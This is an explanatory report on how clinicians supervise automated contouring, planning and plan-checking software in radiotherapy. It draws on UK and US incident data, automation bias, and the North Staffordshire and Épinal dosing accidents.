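# Human supervision of automated planning and treatment tools in radiotherapy

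## How radiotherapy is planned, what is automated and who checks it

Radiotherapy is the treatment of disease, mostly cancer, with ionising radiation. About half of all people with cancer receive it at some point, according to *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* (Buchner, Osuala and colleagues, 2026), a review of contouring software. Most commonly, a machine called a linear accelerator directs high-energy X-rays at the tumour from outside the body, usually in small daily doses, called fractions, over several weeks. The beam also damages healthy tissue, so before the first fraction a team uses a scan of the patient to plan where the dose should and should not go.

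Software now does much of that planning. It outlines organs, proposes beam arrangements, checks finished plans against rules and, in some departments, redesigns the treatment while the patient lies on the table. Clinicians remain responsible for the result, and human supervision is their work to find the software's mistakes before the radiation reaches the patient.

### One patient, from scan to treatment

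A man with cancer confined to his prostate is a good example, because the treatment is common and a large trial settled most of its details. For radiotherapy to the prostate alone, the Royal College of Radiologists' *Radiotherapy dose fractionation* recommends 60 gray (Gy) in 20 fractions over four weeks, or 3 Gy each weekday. The gray is the unit of absorbed dose, equal to one joule of energy per kilogram of tissue. The schedule comes from CHHiP, a British trial in 3,216 men that compared it with the older course of 74 Gy in 37 fractions and with a slightly lower dose, 57 Gy in 19 fractions.

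British law gives distinct roles to the people who handle his treatment. The Radiotherapy Board explains these roles for clinical staff in *Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations* (2020). The referrer requests the exposure. The practitioner decides whether the benefit outweighs the harm. An operator carries out a practical task, such as outlining an organ, checking a plan or starting the beam, and is personally responsible for it. The doctor in charge of his radiotherapy is the clinical oncologist, called a radiation oncologist elsewhere. This doctor is often both referrer and practitioner, and acts as an operator when drawing a contour.

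Planning starts with a CT scan. Therapeutic radiographers, who also run the treatment machines, scan the patient while his bladder is comfortably full and his rectum is empty. Both organs press on the prostate, and the team wants it in the same place every day. The scan slices are no more than 5 mm apart if the radiographers follow the trial procedure in *Forward- and Inverse-Planned Intensity-Modulated Radiotherapy in the CHHiP Trial*. A doctor may have put small markers into the prostate about two weeks before the scan so that it shows up on later images.

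On this scan the oncologist draws the clinical target volume (CTV), which is the visible tumour plus the surrounding tissue that may hold microscopic disease. For prostate cancer, the CTV normally includes the whole gland. How much more to include depends on the risk that the cancer has spread. *PTV margin definition in hypofractionated IGRT of localized prostate cancer*, a Zurich study, used the prostate alone for low-risk men, added a third of the seminal vesicles (two small glands behind the prostate) for intermediate-risk men, and included the vesicles for high-risk men.

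Someone must also outline the organs at risk, the healthy organs near the target whose dose the plan has to limit. Here they are the bladder, rectum, bowel and femoral heads (the tops of the thigh bones). A dosimetrist, who specialises in designing treatment plans, often does this. The Radiotherapy Board says that either the oncologist can review the dosimetrist's outlines and take responsibility for them, or the department's written procedure can make the dosimetrist responsible. The Board wants the procedure to state in advance which of them is responsible if an outline, such as that of the rectum, is wrong. The oncologist also signs the prescription, which sets the dose, the number of fractions and the volume to treat.

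The prostate shifts a little from day to day, so planners add a safety margin around the CTV to make the planning target volume (PTV). *A randomised assessment of image guided radiotherapy within a phase 3 trial* (Murray, Griffin and colleagues, 2020) tested smaller margins with daily imaging in the CHHiP trial, which used three targets at three dose levels. On the side facing the rectum, the standard margins were 10, 5 and 0 mm, with the smallest for the highest dose. One group of men had margins of 6, 3 and 0 mm instead. The mean dose at the surface of the rectum was 28.9 Gy in that group, against 33.9 Gy in men who had the same imaging and standard margins. But departments that shrink their margins can no longer rely on them to compensate for a mistake in the contour, as the Royal College of Radiologists points out in its *Guidance on auto-contouring in radiotherapy* (2024).

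A dosimetrist or physicist then designs the plan. The planner enters a dose for the target and limits for each organ, and a search algorithm called an optimiser adjusts the shape and strength of the beams until the calculated dose is as close as possible to those goals. Every later step depends on the contours, because the optimiser applies the limits to each organ as drawn. If the rectum is drawn in the wrong place, the plan may not protect all of the actual rectum.

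The oncologist inspects the calculated dose and approves the plan. For a simple standard technique, the Radiotherapy Board accepts that a trained operator can approve the plan against a protocol, but only a practitioner may approve one that has to be modified to balance risk and benefit. A medical physicist then checks the finished plan before the first fraction, a step called the physics plan review. The reviewer is normally not the person who made the plan. In a sample staffing chart in the Board's guidance, staff at level 1 may do a planning task, but only those at level 2 or above may independently check a colleague's.

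The approved plan goes to the record-and-verify system (the Board's term is oncology management system), a database that stores the plan and sends it to the linear accelerator. On each of the 20 days, radiographers confirm the patient's identity, position him, take an image and compare it with the planning scan. In the imaging groups that Murray and colleagues studied, staff corrected any offset of 2 mm or more before treatment. This daily check corrects the patient's position, but if the oncologist outlined the target wrongly on the planning scan, the error remains for all 20 fractions unless someone notices. In the Board's sample risk assessment, the safeguard against a wrongly marked target is two later checks by planning staff, and the suggested improvement is review by another clinician.

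### What the software does

Tools along this pathway propose something for a person to accept or change, check something that already exists, or carry out what a person has approved.

| Tool | Job | What it does | Who answers for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-contouring | Proposes | Outlines organs, and some targets, on the planning scan | Whoever approves the contours, usually the oncologist |
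| Automated planning | Proposes | Builds margins and optimiser goals, or a whole plan | The planner, then the oncologist who approves the plan |
| Automated plan check | Checks | Compares a plan with rules or expected values and flags differences | The physicist who reviews the plan |
| Record-and-verify system | Executes | Sends the plan to the machine, compares settings, logs each fraction | The radiographers who deliver the treatment |
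| Online adaptive system | All three | Redraws contours and replans on the day's scan | The staff who approve the new plan at the machine |

Auto-contouring software is either atlas-based or, more recently, based on deep learning. Atlas-based systems hold a library of 20 or more scans that experts have outlined. The software warps a library scan to match the new patient and carries the outlines across. This works poorly when the patient's anatomy differs from the library, for instance after surgery or around a large tumour. For deep learning systems, developers train a neural network on many labelled scans, and the network then assigns each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) of a new scan to a structure. Buchner and colleagues report that US regulators cleared the first commercial atlas product for radiotherapy in 2008 and the first deep learning one in 2018. They also found that deep learning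 tools were consistently more accurate than atlases and that staff spent less time correcting their output. Researchers have since turned to models that use written clinical information as well as images, but routine clinics still mostly use atlases and single-purpose networks.

Targets are harder to outline automatically than organs. The edge of a bladder is visible on the scan, but the outer limit of a CTV has to be inferred from tumour biology, stage and previous surgery, and much of this information is not in the image. The man with prostate cancer is a favourable case because most of his CTV is a visible organ, which software can outline like any other. However, whether to include the seminal vesicles depends on his risk group, and for a high-risk patient even a flawless outline of the prostate alone would be the wrong target. A reviewer who checks only whether the line follows the edge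 of the gland will miss this error.

Automated planning can be as simple as a script. GenesisCare's *Prostate Radiotherapy Protocol UK* (2018) describes one for the CHHiP schedule that, at the clinician's request, generates the PTVs, the optimiser's objectives and the extra structures that planners use to shape the dose. More advanced tools learn from past plans what dose each organ should receive and set the goals to match. Planners make fewer slips with either kind of tool, but an error in a script will be repeated for every patient until somebody finds it.

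An automated plan check tests a treatment plan against a set of rules but does not design the plan. It can confirm that the plan and prescription both specify 60 Gy in 20 fractions, or flag a rectum contour with an improbable volume. If no rule covers an error, the check raises no flag, so a clean result may mean either that the plan is sound or that the rules are incomplete. The physicist therefore has to know which errors the rules do not cover.

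The record-and-verify system compares the machine's settings with the stored ones and can stop the beam if they differ, which guards against slips at the console. It involves no clinical judgement, so a plan with the target in the wrong place will pass if the settings match.

In online adaptive radiotherapy, contouring, planning, checking and delivery all happen in a single visit. The Royal College of Radiologists noted in 2024 that many such systems still carried contours over from an earlier scan and relied on staff to draw the rest by hand. It also warned that a contouring tool for this purpose needs training on images from the treatment machine, which differ from planning scans. An oncologist with doubts about an ordinary plan can come back to it the next morning, but staff have less time to check an adaptive plan because the patient is already on the treatment table.

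### Why reviewing differs from drawing

Automation bias and anchoring make a finished product hard to check. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. Anchoring is the tendency for a first answer, such as a contour already on the screen, to influence later judgement. The two overlap, but anchoring doesn't depend on trust in computers, and a colleague's outline could have the same effect. In an example from the College's guidance, a user who outlines the structures by hand before looking at the software's version may rate that version's accuracy differently from someone who saw it at the start. Researchers measure these effects by planting errors in cases and counting how many the reviewers find.

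Reviewing a contour is also a different task from drawing one. A person drawing a rectum has to look at every slice, whereas a reviewer can scroll through without examining each one. Automatic contours tend to have smooth edges and a plausible shape, which makes some errors difficult to see, and the errors are often not ones a colleague would make. The software may skip a slice in the middle of an organ, leave a hole in it, omit the gas in a loop of bowel, or draw the outline wrongly around a metal hip replacement, which is not rare in men of this age. A reviewer who learned to spot errors by checking trainees' work may look in the wrong places. Reviewers also sometimes spend time editing harmless differences until the outline looks hand-drawn, with little or no effect on the plan.

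For these reasons the College treats review as a separate skill that needs its own training. It also insists that reviewers keep up their drawing skills, if necessary by outlining some cases from scratch. This is awkward because the software saves time by letting people stop practising the skill they need to check its output.

### How many departments use these tools

The best recent figures come from the UK, where heads of service at every cancer centre answered the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Oncology Census 2025*, for which data collection began in October 2025. Staff used AI to outline tumours or organs in 81% of centres, and for quality assurance and plan checks in 35%. Overall, AI was used in all centres in Wales, 83% in England, 60% in Scotland and 50% in Northern Ireland, though the smaller nations have so few centres that one purchase changes the percentage a lot.

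Use of AI has probably risen since 2024, but not necessarily by 18 points. In a press release, *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*, the College compared the 81% with 63% for 2024. But its earlier briefing (Royal College of Radiologists, 2025) describes the 63% as centres that had deployed AI tools within the past year, whereas the 81% includes every centre using AI in 2025, whenever it started. The closer match for 2025 is the 66% of centres that implemented some form of AI during the year. The census also puts tumours and organs in one category, so it cannot show how many centres let software draw targets, and its question about AI in plan checking may miss departments that run ordinary rule-based scripts.

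Among centres using AI for contouring, 76% of heads of service reported less work and 24% reported no change. Among those using it for quality assurance and plan checks, 22% reported less work and 78% no change. These figures are the impressions of people who run oncology services. Nobody timed the work, and less work for oncologists may well mean more work for physicists.

The College had raised that possibility in its 2024 guidance, warning that time saved on contouring could be taken up by extra replans when a physics check or a colleague's review finds a contouring error. Testing a tool before use and monitoring it afterwards are also new work. In an abstract for the 2026 congress of ESTRO, the European radiotherapy society, Nigel Anderson of the Icon Group in Australia describes a shift in radiographers' work from manual tasks to evaluative decisions, which does not obviously reduce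 the amount of work. Does automation remove checking work, move it to other people and other times, or add to it?

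## What incident reports show about errors that reach patients

Every NHS radiotherapy department in the UK reports its mistakes to a national scheme, and many American departments report to a similar one. These reports are the largest body of evidence about which errors reach patients and where staff caught the others. They are much less useful for judging automation, because neither scheme reliably separates software errors from user errors.

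### From a mistake to a coded report

An incident learning system collects reports of errors and near misses so that other departments can avoid repeating them. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) runs the British system, which began in 2010. Reporting is voluntary, although the law separately requires departments to notify a regulator of the most serious incidents.

A report begins when a staff member notices something wrong. The department investigates, then describes the event using standard codes from UKHSA's *National patient safety radiotherapy event taxonomy*, published in May 2025. Staff code the event's severity, the step where it began, any later steps involved, the step where someone found it, the contributory factors and the type of treatment. They also add a short description in their own words.

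One of the taxonomy's worked examples involves a patient on the prostate schedule from the previous section, 60 Gy in 20 fractions. On the sixth day, the machine delivered the first of two arcs (sweeps of the beam around the patient) and then broke down. Staff moved the patient to another machine, took a second positioning scan and delivered the remaining arc. The patient received the correct treatment and one extra scan. This is a Level 3 event with the contributory factor "equipment or IT network failure".

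The table lists levels 1 to 5 and the number of reports at each in 2024 and 2025. The levels also cover safety events in the MRI scanners that departments use for planning.

| Level | Meaning | Typical example | Reports, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reportable incident | Serious enough that the department must notify a regulator | The beam misses the target completely | 584 (2.3%) |
| 2. Moderate incident | Below the legal threshold but possibly significant for the patient | Staff misalign an image and treat outside local tolerances | 193 (0.7%) |
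| 3. Minor incident | A departure from the intended radiation, of no real or potential significance | A machine fault leads to an extra image | 10,751 (41.6%) |
| 4. Good catch | Staff stop the error before it becomes an incident | Radiographers spot a wrong set-up instruction before imaging | 6,020 (23.3%) |
| 5. Other non-conformance | A breach of procedure that does not directly affect treatment | Staff book the wrong appointment | 8,283 (32.1%) |

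An event's level is a poor guide to whether the treatment itself went wrong. In another of UKHSA's examples, radiographers treating a breast cancer patient put the imaging panel in the wrong place twice, so they needed three images where one should have been enough. They then treated the patient correctly, but this is a Level 1 event. A Level 2 event, by contrast, may affect tumour control or damage healthy tissue.

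Coding also takes judgement. For 2024 and 2025, departments fully coded 63.6% of the reports they sent, and UKHSA's reviewers amended nearly a fifth of those. The reviewers look at every report at Levels 1 to 4 but only a tenth of those at Level 5.

### What reached patients in the UK

The two-year figures come from UKHSA's *Biennial radiotherapy event data analysis and learning report*, published in August 2026. Departments reported 25,831 events, an estimated 6.4 per 1,000 attendances, up from 5.7 in 2022 and 2023. Of these events, 97.0% were Levels 3 to 5, which have little or no effect on the patient's outcome.

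Events that reached a patient in some form (Levels 1 to 3) account for 45% of reports, and most were trivial. The two largest groups at Level 3 were problems taking images at the treatment machine (3,389 reports) and the handling of unexpected events such as a breakdown (1,691). Equipment or IT failure contributed to 63% of the first group and 89% of the second.

Of the 584 legally reportable events, 158 affected the delivery of treatment, usually for a single fraction. The rest mostly involved planning scans or positioning images. UKHSA regards a recent reduction in reportable events linked to treatment delivery as a sign of tangible improvement, but the total of 158 is higher than the 100 in its *Biennial radiotherapy error data analysis and learning report*, which covers 2022 and 2023. Based on the agency's estimates of activity, the rate rose from 0.25 to 0.36 per 1,000 prescriptions,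 which is now about one reported event in every 2,750.

The improvement that UKHSA describes came late in the period. Reportable events affecting delivery fell from a peak of 0.8% of all reports in the second quarter of 2024 to 0.3% in the last quarter of 2025. The fall may shrink as late reports arrive, and better reporting could explain some of the earlier rise, so it is unclear from these figures whether treatment became safer.

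More recent data give a clearer breakdown. UKHSA's *Triannual RTE analysis and learning report* for April to July 2026 (RTE stands for radiotherapy event) covers 5,424 reports, of which 138 were legally reportable:

| What happened | Reportable events |
|---|---|
| Extra images to verify the patient's position | 98 |
| Extra planning scans | 11 |
| Treatment delivery affected | 24 |
| Other | 5 |

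About one report in 226 therefore described a reportable event that affected treatment. This figure may undercount wrong treatments because it excludes 47 Level 2 events. UKHSA did not break those down in the same way, and some may also have changed the dose.

Because 98 of the 138 events were extra positioning images, the number of reportable incidents mainly measures repeat imaging, which delivers far less radiation than treatment. The number also depends on where regulators set the reporting threshold, so it can change even when a department's faults do not. Regulators revised their guidance on multiple exposures in August 2024, and UKHSA thinks this probably contributed to the decline in Level 1 events after the end of 2024.

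Equipment or IT failure rose from 10.3% of contributory factors in 2021 (roughly 1,260) to 17.0% in 2025 (roughly 2,970). The rise may not reflect departments' adoption of automated tools over the same years, because the examples UKHSA gives are mostly of hardware, such as imaging equipment that fails during a scan or a linear accelerator that stops partway through an arc. The taxonomy reserves the code for a malfunction that leads directly to an event. Software that outlines the wrong loop of bowel has not necessarily malfunctioned in that sense, and staff may well attribute the error to another factor.

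Human slips remain the most common factor. Their share fell from 31.2% to 26.7%, but their estimated number rose from about 3,800 to 4,700 because departments were recording many more factors of every kind. The lower share is therefore not good evidence that automation reduced slips.

Contouring errors are the most relevant to automated planning. Over the two years, 525 reports described events that began with contouring, the outlining of targets and organs. Staff classed 232 of these as good catches and 241 as Level 5, which leaves 52, or about one in ten, that reached a patient as an incident. Regulators also shared summaries of 534 closed reportable incidents with UKHSA, and 18 of those began with contouring.

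These numbers are small. Departments may be good at finding contouring errors before treatment, or they may miss many of them altogether. A rectum drawn slightly too small still looks like a rectum, so it is easier to overlook than a machine breakdown, and errors that nobody notices are not reported. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Checks that worked and checks that failed

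UKHSA also counts how often safety barriers work. These are checks added to the core work of planning and treating to prevent, catch or limit errors. The agency recorded 10,144 cases in which a barrier worked and 9,205 in which one failed. Several barriers are end-of-process checks, in which staff confirm that everything is in order before the patient or plan moves to the next stage.

| Barrier | Times effective | Times ineffective |
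|---|---|---|
| Approval of images at the treatment machine | 3,149 | 1,122 |
| Review of the patient's notes during the course | 1,066 | 289 |
| End-of-process checks at treatment | 847 | 1,022 |
| End-of-process checks of the treatment plan | 507 | 925 |
| End-of-process checks of data entry | 488 | 1,015 |
| End-of-process checks at the planning scan | 231 | 827 |

Image approval, the daily comparison with the planning scan, was the most common effective barrier (31.0%) and also the most common ineffective one (12.2%). The four kinds of end-of-process check together made up about 20% of the effective barriers and 41.2% of the ineffective ones.

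Dividing one column by the other does not show what share of errors each check catches. The result would be three in four for image approval and about one in three for the check of the treatment plan, but these figures would be meaningless because UKHSA draws the two columns from different codes. It takes the effective barriers from the code for how someone found the event, and the ineffective ones from the codes for the steps the event passed through. A single report can contain several failures.

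A dosimetrist might leave an instruction about bladder filling off a prostate patient's plan. The people checking the plan and the data entry both miss the omission, but a radiographer notices it on the first day of treatment. This error counts as two ineffective checks and one effective check, even though the system as a whole worked. A department with more checks can therefore record more failed checks for each error it catches.

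Some checks also have more chances to catch an error than others. Radiographers may approve an image at all 20 of this patient's fractions, while a colleague checks the finished plan once. Some errors are also easier to catch. In 689 of the 3,149 events found at image approval, the original problem was in producing the image itself, for example because the panel was in the wrong position. Noticing that half the pelvis is missing from an image is little evidence of how well the same check would reveal a planning error. Matching the patient to the planning scan also does not correct a target outlined wrongly on that scan.

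Both columns also leave out errors that nobody found and errors that staff corrected without reporting. To calculate a detection rate, researchers must know how many errors the checker was shown, including the ones the checker missed. They can know that total when they plant the errors themselves, as in the plan-checking experiments described later.

The two lists still show where departments rely on people to catch mistakes late in the pathway. UKHSA notes that many of the barriers that fail most often are designed to detect errors after they have happened, and depend on human attention. It questions how independent these checks are and how vulnerable they are to cognitive bias, and it wants departments to prevent more errors earlier. That seems right, and the argument holds whether or not the percentages are detection rates.

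UKHSA's classification, however, lists outlining the target and organs as a safety barrier, although it is a core task. Reports cite it as an ineffective barrier 619 times. The same category can therefore include both an oncologist who draws a contour badly and one who fails to correct a bad contour from the software, which is the most important distinction for research on automation.

The share of good catches also fell, from 26.3% of reports in 2021 to 22.9% in 2025, while minor incidents rose from 35.2% to 43.1%. Machine breakdowns account for much of the growth in minor incidents, and a breakdown during an arc can't become a good catch, however carefully staff check. The shift is therefore weak evidence that staff are getting worse at catching errors.

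### The American reports and the shift in 2021

The main American scheme is the Radiation Oncology Incident Learning System (RO-ILS), sponsored by the American Society for Radiation Oncology (ASTRO) and the American Association of Physicists in Medicine. By 2019 more than 500 facilities had joined, about a quarter of those in the country, according to ASTRO's *First Five Years of Experience* (2020). The RO-ILS database held 38,232 events by early 2024. Federal law gives departments legal protection for what they report, which makes them more willing to take part.

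The RO-ILS event class closest to the public idea of a radiotherapy error is the "therapeutic radiation incident", which ASTRO's *RO-ILS Data Elements* defines as a radiation dose not delivered as intended, with or without harm. For these incidents, staff record how far the delivered dose departed from the total planned for the whole course. In figures from RO-ILS (2023), the dose to the target differed from the plan by 5% or less in 1,426 of 1,744 cases (82%). Not all of the other 18% were larger errors in the target dose, because the form has separate options for healthy organs and for cases where the question doesn't apply.

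Whether a missed fraction stays within the 5% limit depends on the number of fractions. For the man having 60 Gy in 20 fractions, 5% of the total is 3 Gy, which is one day's dose. Radiographers could miss his prostate completely for one day and the event would still fall into the mildest category. In a course of five equal fractions, the same mistake would reduce the target's dose by 20%.

The dose figures would also leave out systematic errors in automated planning, such as a script that repeats one mistake in every plan. On the current form, set out in ASTRO's *RO-ILS My Review Data Elements*, reporters indicate whether a systematic error affected several patients. If they answer yes, they enter the number of patients and are not shown the question about dose.

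Narrative analysis has been more informative than the totals for more serious events. In 2018, the expert reviewers for RO-ILS published a study of 396 high-priority events that looked for common routes to error. One major route was a wrong shift, in which staff move the patient by the wrong amount or in the wrong direction from the reference marks to the treatment position. This error happens at the couch, long after any software has finished the contours and the plan.

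In the American data, the share of events that occurred during treatment delivery, which includes imaging at the machine, rose from an average of 26% in 2017 to 2020 to 41% in 2021. A smaller share than usual occurred during planning and the checks before treatment. Evans and Weintraub, both members of the council that reviews RO-ILS reports, considered possible causes in *2021 Safety Error Reporting Trends* (2022).

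They suggested that automation might be one reason. If departments had automated more of their planning, there might have been fewer planning errors, so delivery errors would make up a larger share of the total. Cameras that track the patient's surface might also have revealed errors at the machine that used to go unnoticed. But the pandemic could also explain the rise in several ways. Radiographers had to keep working on site through staff shortages, while many planners worked from home. Tired staff may also have stopped reporting planning errors that a routine check had caught and reported only the errors at the machine, which would raise the percentage even if the number of delivery errors stayed the same.

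The later data make automation an unlikely explanation. The share of events occurring at delivery was 44% (635 of 1,437) in the last quarter of 2021 (RO-ILS, 2022) but 30% in the next quarter, according to the following report (RO-ILS, 2022). It was 31% at the end of 2022, and RO-ILS's *Aggregate Data Report* (2024) gives 29% for the first quarter of 2024. Departments did not abandon automated planning in early 2022, so if it had caused the shift, the share should have stayed high or kept rising. A temporary cause, such as disruption during the pandemic or a change in which departments were reporting, fits better, although the published totals do not show which it was.

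### Where an automation error goes in the codes

Three of the UK taxonomy's 213 codes for steps in the pathway mention artificial intelligence. All three are in the group for new equipment: configuring it, commissioning it (testing it locally before use) and preparing data files for planning systems. These codes would cover an error in which a department set up its contouring software with the wrong settings, but not an ordinary case in which correctly installed software produces a bad contour.

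That case belongs under the code for outlining targets and organs, whose description includes auto-contouring, manual outlining and wrongly expanded margins. A contour across the wrong edge of the rectum therefore gets the same code whether software or an oncologist drew it.

The list of contributory factors also has no code for automation or artificial intelligence, though it has codes for slips, poor communication, inadequate training, badly designed equipment and much else. The description of "slips and lapses" mentions "involuntary automaticity", but this means a person doing a familiar task without thinking. If a reviewer accepted a contour because the computer usually gets it right, the error could be coded as a slip or lapse, a failure to recognise a hazard, or a failure to follow the review procedure. Departments could therefore code the same error differently, and none of these codes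 would show that software was involved.

Incident reports may reveal more about errors in online adaptive radiotherapy. The 2025 taxonomy introduced codes for the type of treatment, including one for this technique. Under its rules, staff should code the task that failed, even if they carried it out at the machine, so an error in the day's automatic contours should count as a contouring error at an adaptive treatment. But departments have been slow to use the new treatment codes, which appeared in only 5.5% of reports in May 2025 and 41.7% in December. Adaptive treatment was not among the eight most common types in that period, and the eighth had 43 reports, so adaptive treatment had at most that many, too few to analyse. Nor is a low count evidence of safety without knowing how many adaptive fractions departments delivered.

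RO-ILS has similar gaps. No option on its form identifies automation or AI as the cause of a problem. The form lists incorrect or missing contours as a type of problem, and its contributing factors include software problems, poor design for human use and "expectation bias", the tendency to see what one expects to see. Expectation bias is close to automation bias, but it would apply equally to a physicist who trusted a colleague.

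One advantage of the American form is that staff who mark an event as equipment-related can name the product and add its software version. With enough such entries, an analyst could search for every report involving one version of a planning system. But the search would miss a bad contour unless the reporter thought of it as an equipment problem. The program has not yet published a themed report on automation or AI. The nine listed in ASTRO's *RO-ILS Education* cover other topics, such as peer review, rushing and surface guidance.

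### Comparing software with people

The missing codes could be fixed fairly easily, but it is harder to find the right denominator, the number of patients among whom the errors occurred. In a hypothetical department that treats 1,000 patients, 900 have contours from software and 100 have contours drawn by hand. Staff report nine serious contouring errors in the first group and two in the second. The error rate is 1% with software and 2% without it, even though software was involved in nine of the eleven errors.

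Even those rates might not be a fair comparison. Departments tend to draw contours by hand when the software performs poorly, and those cases are harder for anyone to contour. A fair comparison needs cases of similar difficulty in both groups, and reviewers who check both groups equally carefully for errors.

National schemes have no comparable data. UKHSA can estimate attendances and prescriptions, but not how many of those prescriptions relied on automatic contours. The Royal College of Radiologists' census counts the centres that use AI, not the patients they use it for. The United States may soon have few departments without AI left to serve as a comparison. According to an article in an ASTRO magazine (2026), anyone who practises radiation oncology is almost certainly using AI, and most of the roughly 70 devices cleared for the specialty do auto-segmentation (auto-contouring).

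Under-reporting also distorts the numerator. Evans and Weintraub cite an estimate that voluntary schemes receive reports of only about 10% of events. In the UK, individual providers submitted between 12 and 2,242 reports over two years, a range that differences in size are unlikely to explain. In a UKHSA survey from September 2024, every provider said it reported Level 1 events, but fewer than half reported events at all five levels. A department that looks dangerous in the national figures may just report more of its events.

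Reports are probably not missing at random, which makes the gaps matter more. Departments are asked to report to RO-ILS any error that gets past the first checkpoint. For a hand-drawn contour, that checkpoint is usually a colleague's review. For an automatic contour, it could be the clinician's correction of the software's draft, or that correction could count as part of producing the contour. If staff take the second view, they won't report the errors they correct, and RO-ILS will receive only those that the clinician also missed. Two departments with the same software and the same reviewers could therefore report very different numbers of contouring errors because they disagree about when review begins.

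The two systems also count errors differently. UKHSA asks for a separate report for each patient affected, and from April to July 2026 it received 208 reports about 72 events, each involving two to 16 patients. RO-ILS records a systematic error as one event and notes the number of patients affected. A faulty script that affected 16 men could therefore appear as 16 reports in Britain and one in America. Anyone using the totals to track automated errors would need to correct for this.

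A single well-described event is still enough to establish that a particular failure can happen, and it often shows other departments what to check, even when nobody knows how common the failure is. ASTRO's *Wrong Vertebral Body Alignment Using Auto-Registration for SBRT* concerns a near miss in high-dose treatment of the spine, where image-alignment software can align to the wrong vertebra because neighbouring ones look so alike. ASTRO's *RO-ILS Medical Physicist 2024 Great Catch* (2024) describes an error in fusing scans that a physicist found during the second check of the plan. The advice that followed was to verify complex image fusions independently before contouring starts and to give physicists enough time to check plans thoroughly.

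## Accidents and device faults involving automated functions

Inquiries into serious accidents can explain why a check failed, because investigators interview staff and reconstruct the calculations. Five well-documented accidents between 1982 and 2015 involved the amount of radiation rather than the outline of an organ. All five happened before US regulators cleared the first deep learning tool for contouring, but they are still relevant to supervision because in each one staff misunderstood what the software had done.

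Accidents involving automated functions can result from a software fault, a user error, or a mismatch between the program and staff procedures. In a software fault, the program gives a wrong result from correct input. In a user error, the program works properly but someone makes a wrong entry or skips a step. In a mismatch, the program works as designed and staff follow a procedure that used to be right but no longer fits the program.

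### North Staffordshire: a correction applied twice

Until 1982, staff at the North Staffordshire Royal Infirmary in England calculated doses by hand. They normally positioned patients with the skin 100 cm from the radiation source. A beam spreads out as it travels, so a patient closer to the source gets a higher dose in the same time. When the distance was not 100 cm, radiographers corrected for the difference using an unwritten procedure, according to *Accident prevention through treatment planning*, a collection of cases from the International Atomic Energy Agency.

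In autumn 1982 the department began using a computerised planning system. It simplified the calculations for isocentric treatment, in which the machine rotates around a point inside the patient, so staff used that technique more often. In these treatments the skin is usually less than 100 cm from the radiation source. The planning system already corrected for this distance, but the radiographers assumed that they still had to do so, and a physicist approved the second correction.

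The size of the error follows from the inverse-square law. Suppose a tumour lies 10 cm below the skin and 100 cm from the source, which puts the skin at 90 cm. Apart from some smaller effects, the correction factor is (90 ÷ 100)², or 0.81. Staff set the beam in monitor units, the machine's own measure of how much radiation it has delivered. The calculation for one fraction of 2 Gy might go like this:

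1. Without any correction for distance, the fraction needs 300 monitor units.
2. The planning system multiplies 300 by 0.81 and gives 243 units, which is correct.
3. The radiographer multiplies 243 by 0.81 again and sets the machine to 197 units.
4. The dose is proportional to the units, so the patient receives 2 × 197 ÷ 243 = 1.62 Gy, which is 19% too little.

Over 30 fractions, this patient would receive 48.6 Gy instead of 60 Gy. By the same formula, the shortfall is about 5% for a tumour 2.5 cm deep and 34% for one 19 cm deep. These figures are close to the 5 to 35% range that the IAEA reports, although the UK government's *Safer radiotherapy* gives a range of 5 to 30%.

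The error affected 1,045 patients over about nine years. The IAEA counts 492 patients who had a recurrence in the treated area that could be attributed to the error. Some of those cancers might have returned even after the full dose, so 492 is probably an upper limit.

An underdose causes no recognisable symptoms, which helps to explain why nobody noticed the error for so long. It came to light in 1991, when the hospital installed a new planning system whose results differed from those of the old one. According to The Independent's *Physicist in cancer error is reinstated* (1992), the physicist who discovered the error was the one who had made it in 1982.

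According to the IAEA, the program calculated correctly, and staff made the mistake when they used its result. Newspapers instead blamed a fault in a computer or its programming, as in the Roanoke Times' *Computer Error Blamed for Cancer Deaths* (1993). An independent calculation for a single isocentric patient could have revealed the staff's mistake if the person doing it had not shared the radiographers' assumption.

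### Épinal: the wrong wedge and two abandoned checks

Staff treating prostate cancer at the hospital in Épinal, in eastern France, used wedges to reduce the dose to the rectum and bladder. A traditional wedge is a piece of metal that absorbs more of the beam on one side than the other. In May 2004 the department began switching to dynamic wedges, in which one of the machine's jaws moves across the beam during the exposure to produce a similar dose gradient.

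The machine has to deliver more monitor units through a metal wedge than with a dynamic wedge to give the same dose. The International Commission on Radiological Protection's *Preventing Accidental Exposures from New External Beam Radiation Therapy Technologies* (2009) compares the two for a 45-degree wedge on this design of accelerator. At the lower of two beam energies, the metal wedge needs 1.83 times as many units for a field 5 cm square, 1.55 times at 10 cm and 1.12 times at 20 cm. If treatment is planned for a metal wedge but radiographers use a dynamic one, a beam 10 cm square at this energy delivers 55% too much dose.

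The planning software at Épinal was in English and labelled the dynamic wedge option only "EW", with no angle. Some staff selected a metal wedge instead, copied the monitor units to the treatment machine by hand and chose the dynamic wedge there. The software had calculated the monitor units correctly for the metal wedge, so they were wrong for the dynamic wedge.

The department at Epinal had two checks that could have caught the error: an independent calculation of the monitor units, and dose measurements during treatment using small detectors called diodes. Neither was suitable for dynamic wedges without modification, so the department dropped both. *Enquête sur l'accident de radiothérapie d'Epinal* (Wack, Lalande and Seligman, 2007), the official inquiry, found that nobody had prepared for the change to dynamic wedges by adapting the checks or writing a protocol.

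Training was also poor. Two operators each saw one demonstration of the new method, and one of the demonstrations contained a mistake. The two then taught five colleagues, who faithfully copied what they were taught. Wack and colleagues did not hold the operators responsible.

The inquiry identified 23 men who had been overdosed, and ICRP estimates that they received 20 to 35% more radiation than intended. At least ten had severe complications. Four died between September 2005 and September 2006. ICRP attributes all four deaths to the accident, but the inquiry describes one as completely unrelated to it.

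The first symptoms appeared in January 2005. The men went to their family doctors, who referred them to gastroenterologists. The radiotherapy department did not call patients back after treatment, so its staff could not easily see a pattern. Ten men had severe injuries by August. That summer an oncologist and the department's only physicist reviewed the files and found the error.

Even that search missed the 24th victim. IRSN's *Synthèse de l'expertise d'évaluation des pratiques de radiothérapie* (2007), a follow-up by the French radiation safety institute, included a telephone survey of the hospital's other prostate patients. One man reported such serious injuries that investigators re-examined his file and found that he had received the same wrong treatment.

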